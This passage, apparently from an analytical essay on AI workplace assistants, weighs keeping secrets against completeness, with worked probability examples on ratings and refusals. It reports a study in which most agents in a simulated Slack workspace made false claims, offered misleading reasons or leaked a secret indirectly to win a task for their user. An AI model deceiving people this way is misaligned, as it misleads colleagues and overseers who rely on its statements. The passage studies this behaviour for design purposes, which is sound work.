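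The restructuring plan is a different problem because Ben needs to know about the merger to plan his quarter sensibly, but the company doesn't want him to know yet. The merger belongs to both N and F, so no prompt or better model can give him a complete answer and keep the secret. The company has to decide which matters more. Until it announces the merger, it will presumably keep the secret and accept that Ben gets a worse plan.

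How developers measure helpfulness can make even the avoidable conflicts worse. An agent that forwarded all eight items in every office scenario would score 100% on conveyance, so a developer who looked only at that figure would choose the agent that overshares most.

Ratings could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a passage has probability p of being improper for the reader, is worth v to the user if it is proper, and costs the company c if it isn't. The company should want the passage in the answer only if:

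(1 − p)v > pc

But suppose only a share s of that cost affects the user's rating, because the harm mostly falls on other people. The ratings then favour including it if:

(1 − p)v > spc

With p at 5% and c at 50 times v, the expected benefit is 0.95v and the expected harm is 2.5v, so the assistant should leave the passage out. If s is 10%, the ratings reflect only 0.25v of that harm, and training would teach the assistant to include the passage. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the person rating the answer isn't the one harmed by the leak.

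Developers can change what they reward in training. Tamber and colleagues trained small open models on raters' judgments of leaks and omissions, and the models then followed human privacy norms more closely on both the researchers' own test and earlier ones. This training teaches general norms rather than a company's specific access rules, which models can learn through the role-based training described earlier.

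A company also has to decide how much completeness to give up. In the office scenarios, the reasoning prompt lowered GPT-5's conveyance by about 8.1 points and its leakage by 2.3 points. Since each scenario had as many essential items as sensitive ones, the prompt was worth using only if leaking a sensitive item did at least 3.6 times as much harm as omitting an essential one. Leaking a disciplinary file probably does that much harm, but leaking an early draft of a slide may not.

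### How should an assistant decline?

Suppose the assistant has the restructuring plan in its context and correctly decides that Ben shouldn't learn about the merger. Ben then asks, "Is my team going to change this quarter?" If the assistant replies that it can't discuss that, he will suspect that a change is planned. If it says it found no planned changes, it is lying, and he may hire someone whose job will soon disappear.

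The amount a refusal reveals depends on when the assistant refuses:

odds after a refusal = odds before × P(refusal if there is a plan) / P(refusal if there is no plan)

Say Ben thinks there is a 10% chance of a reorganisation. If the assistant refuses to answer 90% of the time when one is planned but only 5% of the time when none is, a refusal raises his estimate to 67%. To reveal nothing, the assistant has to be equally likely to refuse in both cases.

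HR departments already handle some questions this way. If Ana never discusses the reasons for anyone's absence, her refusal to discuss this one tells Ben nothing. An assistant could follow the same policy for absences, pay and reorganisations. Whenever a manager asked about hiring, it could recommend checking headcount plans with HR first, whether or not it had seen a plan. Ben would get an honest suggestion that might prevent an expensive mistake. However, a warning attached to every hiring question soon becomes easy to ignore.

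*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studied what agents do when keeping a secret is awkward. In a simulated Slack workspace, agents had to divide two tasks among four employees. Two had privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them, but one of the two would have to. Other agents kept asking for reasons. An agent could tell the truth, keep the secret, or get its user the preferred task, but it couldn't do all three.

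Of 140 agents that ran on open models and were given a moderate instruction about confidentiality, 135 tried to get the preferred task. Forty-one made false claims, for example about how well the task suited their user. Another 66 misled the others by presenting a true but irrelevant fact as the real reason. The remaining 28 did not deceive anyone, and most openly declined to explain. That response was honest and discreet, but it usually left the tasks unassigned.

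Agents revealed the secret less often when the confidentiality instruction was stronger. With no such instruction, 71% of the 140 agents revealed it, compared with 29% under a moderate instruction and 1% under a strong one. But deception was more common under either instruction. The share of agents that didn't deceive fell from 38% with no instruction to 20% under the moderate one and 21% under the strong one. Telling the agents never to lie didn't noticeably reduce their false claims.

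Newer commercial models differed. GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases but revealed the secret more often than Claude Opus 5, which rarely revealed it and misled more often. Taraz and colleagues used only one scenario and deliberately removed easy ways to keep the secret without lying, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary assistant would lie. Still, the result is a reason for companies that tell an assistant to keep something secret to also give it something honest to say.

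Some agents also revealed the secret indirectly. They checked that a message didn't name the colleague, then wrote that the "pairing" on a task was a problem. That task had only one possible partner, so everyone could work out whom they meant.

Tests of AI agents use different standards for a good refusal. Huang and colleagues gave credit only if the agent said it was withholding something. In the office scenarios, an agent got full marks for leaving out the sensitive items without comment. Neither test checked whether the agent's wording revealed a secret or misled the reader.

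An assistant can usually leave material out without saying so if the material wouldn't change what the reader does. For example, Ana's reply to Ben can name a stand-in without mentioning her pay. But the omission is misleading if the reader will rely on the answer being complete, as when Ben asks for every known risk to his quarter. The assistant should then say that its answer may not cover everything, and do the same for everyone who asks that kind of question.

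The planning system that Staab and colleagues built can ask the user. This can work for Ana's email, since she already knows about the suspension. It doesn't work when Ben is the user, because asking him for permission to show him the restructuring plan would tell him that the plan exists.

### Material the model never receives

A model's tendency to give complete answers matters only for material already in its context. However strong that tendency is, the model can't reveal a file that a permission check has kept out because the asker or a recipient lacks access.

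A model that chooses its own searches can affect what enters its context. If it searches more thoroughly, it may run ten searches where another model would run two, and the extra searches may return a sensitive document, such as a restructuring plan.

Keeping a document out of the context also makes it easier for the assistant to decline honestly. If the company removes Ben's access to the plan's site and he asks about changes to his team, the assistant can truthfully say that it found nothing about them in the documents available to him. It would give the same answer if there were no plan, so the answer doesn't reveal whether one exists. If the site stays open to everyone, the assistant may have the plan in its context when he asks, and then it couldn't truthfully give that answer.
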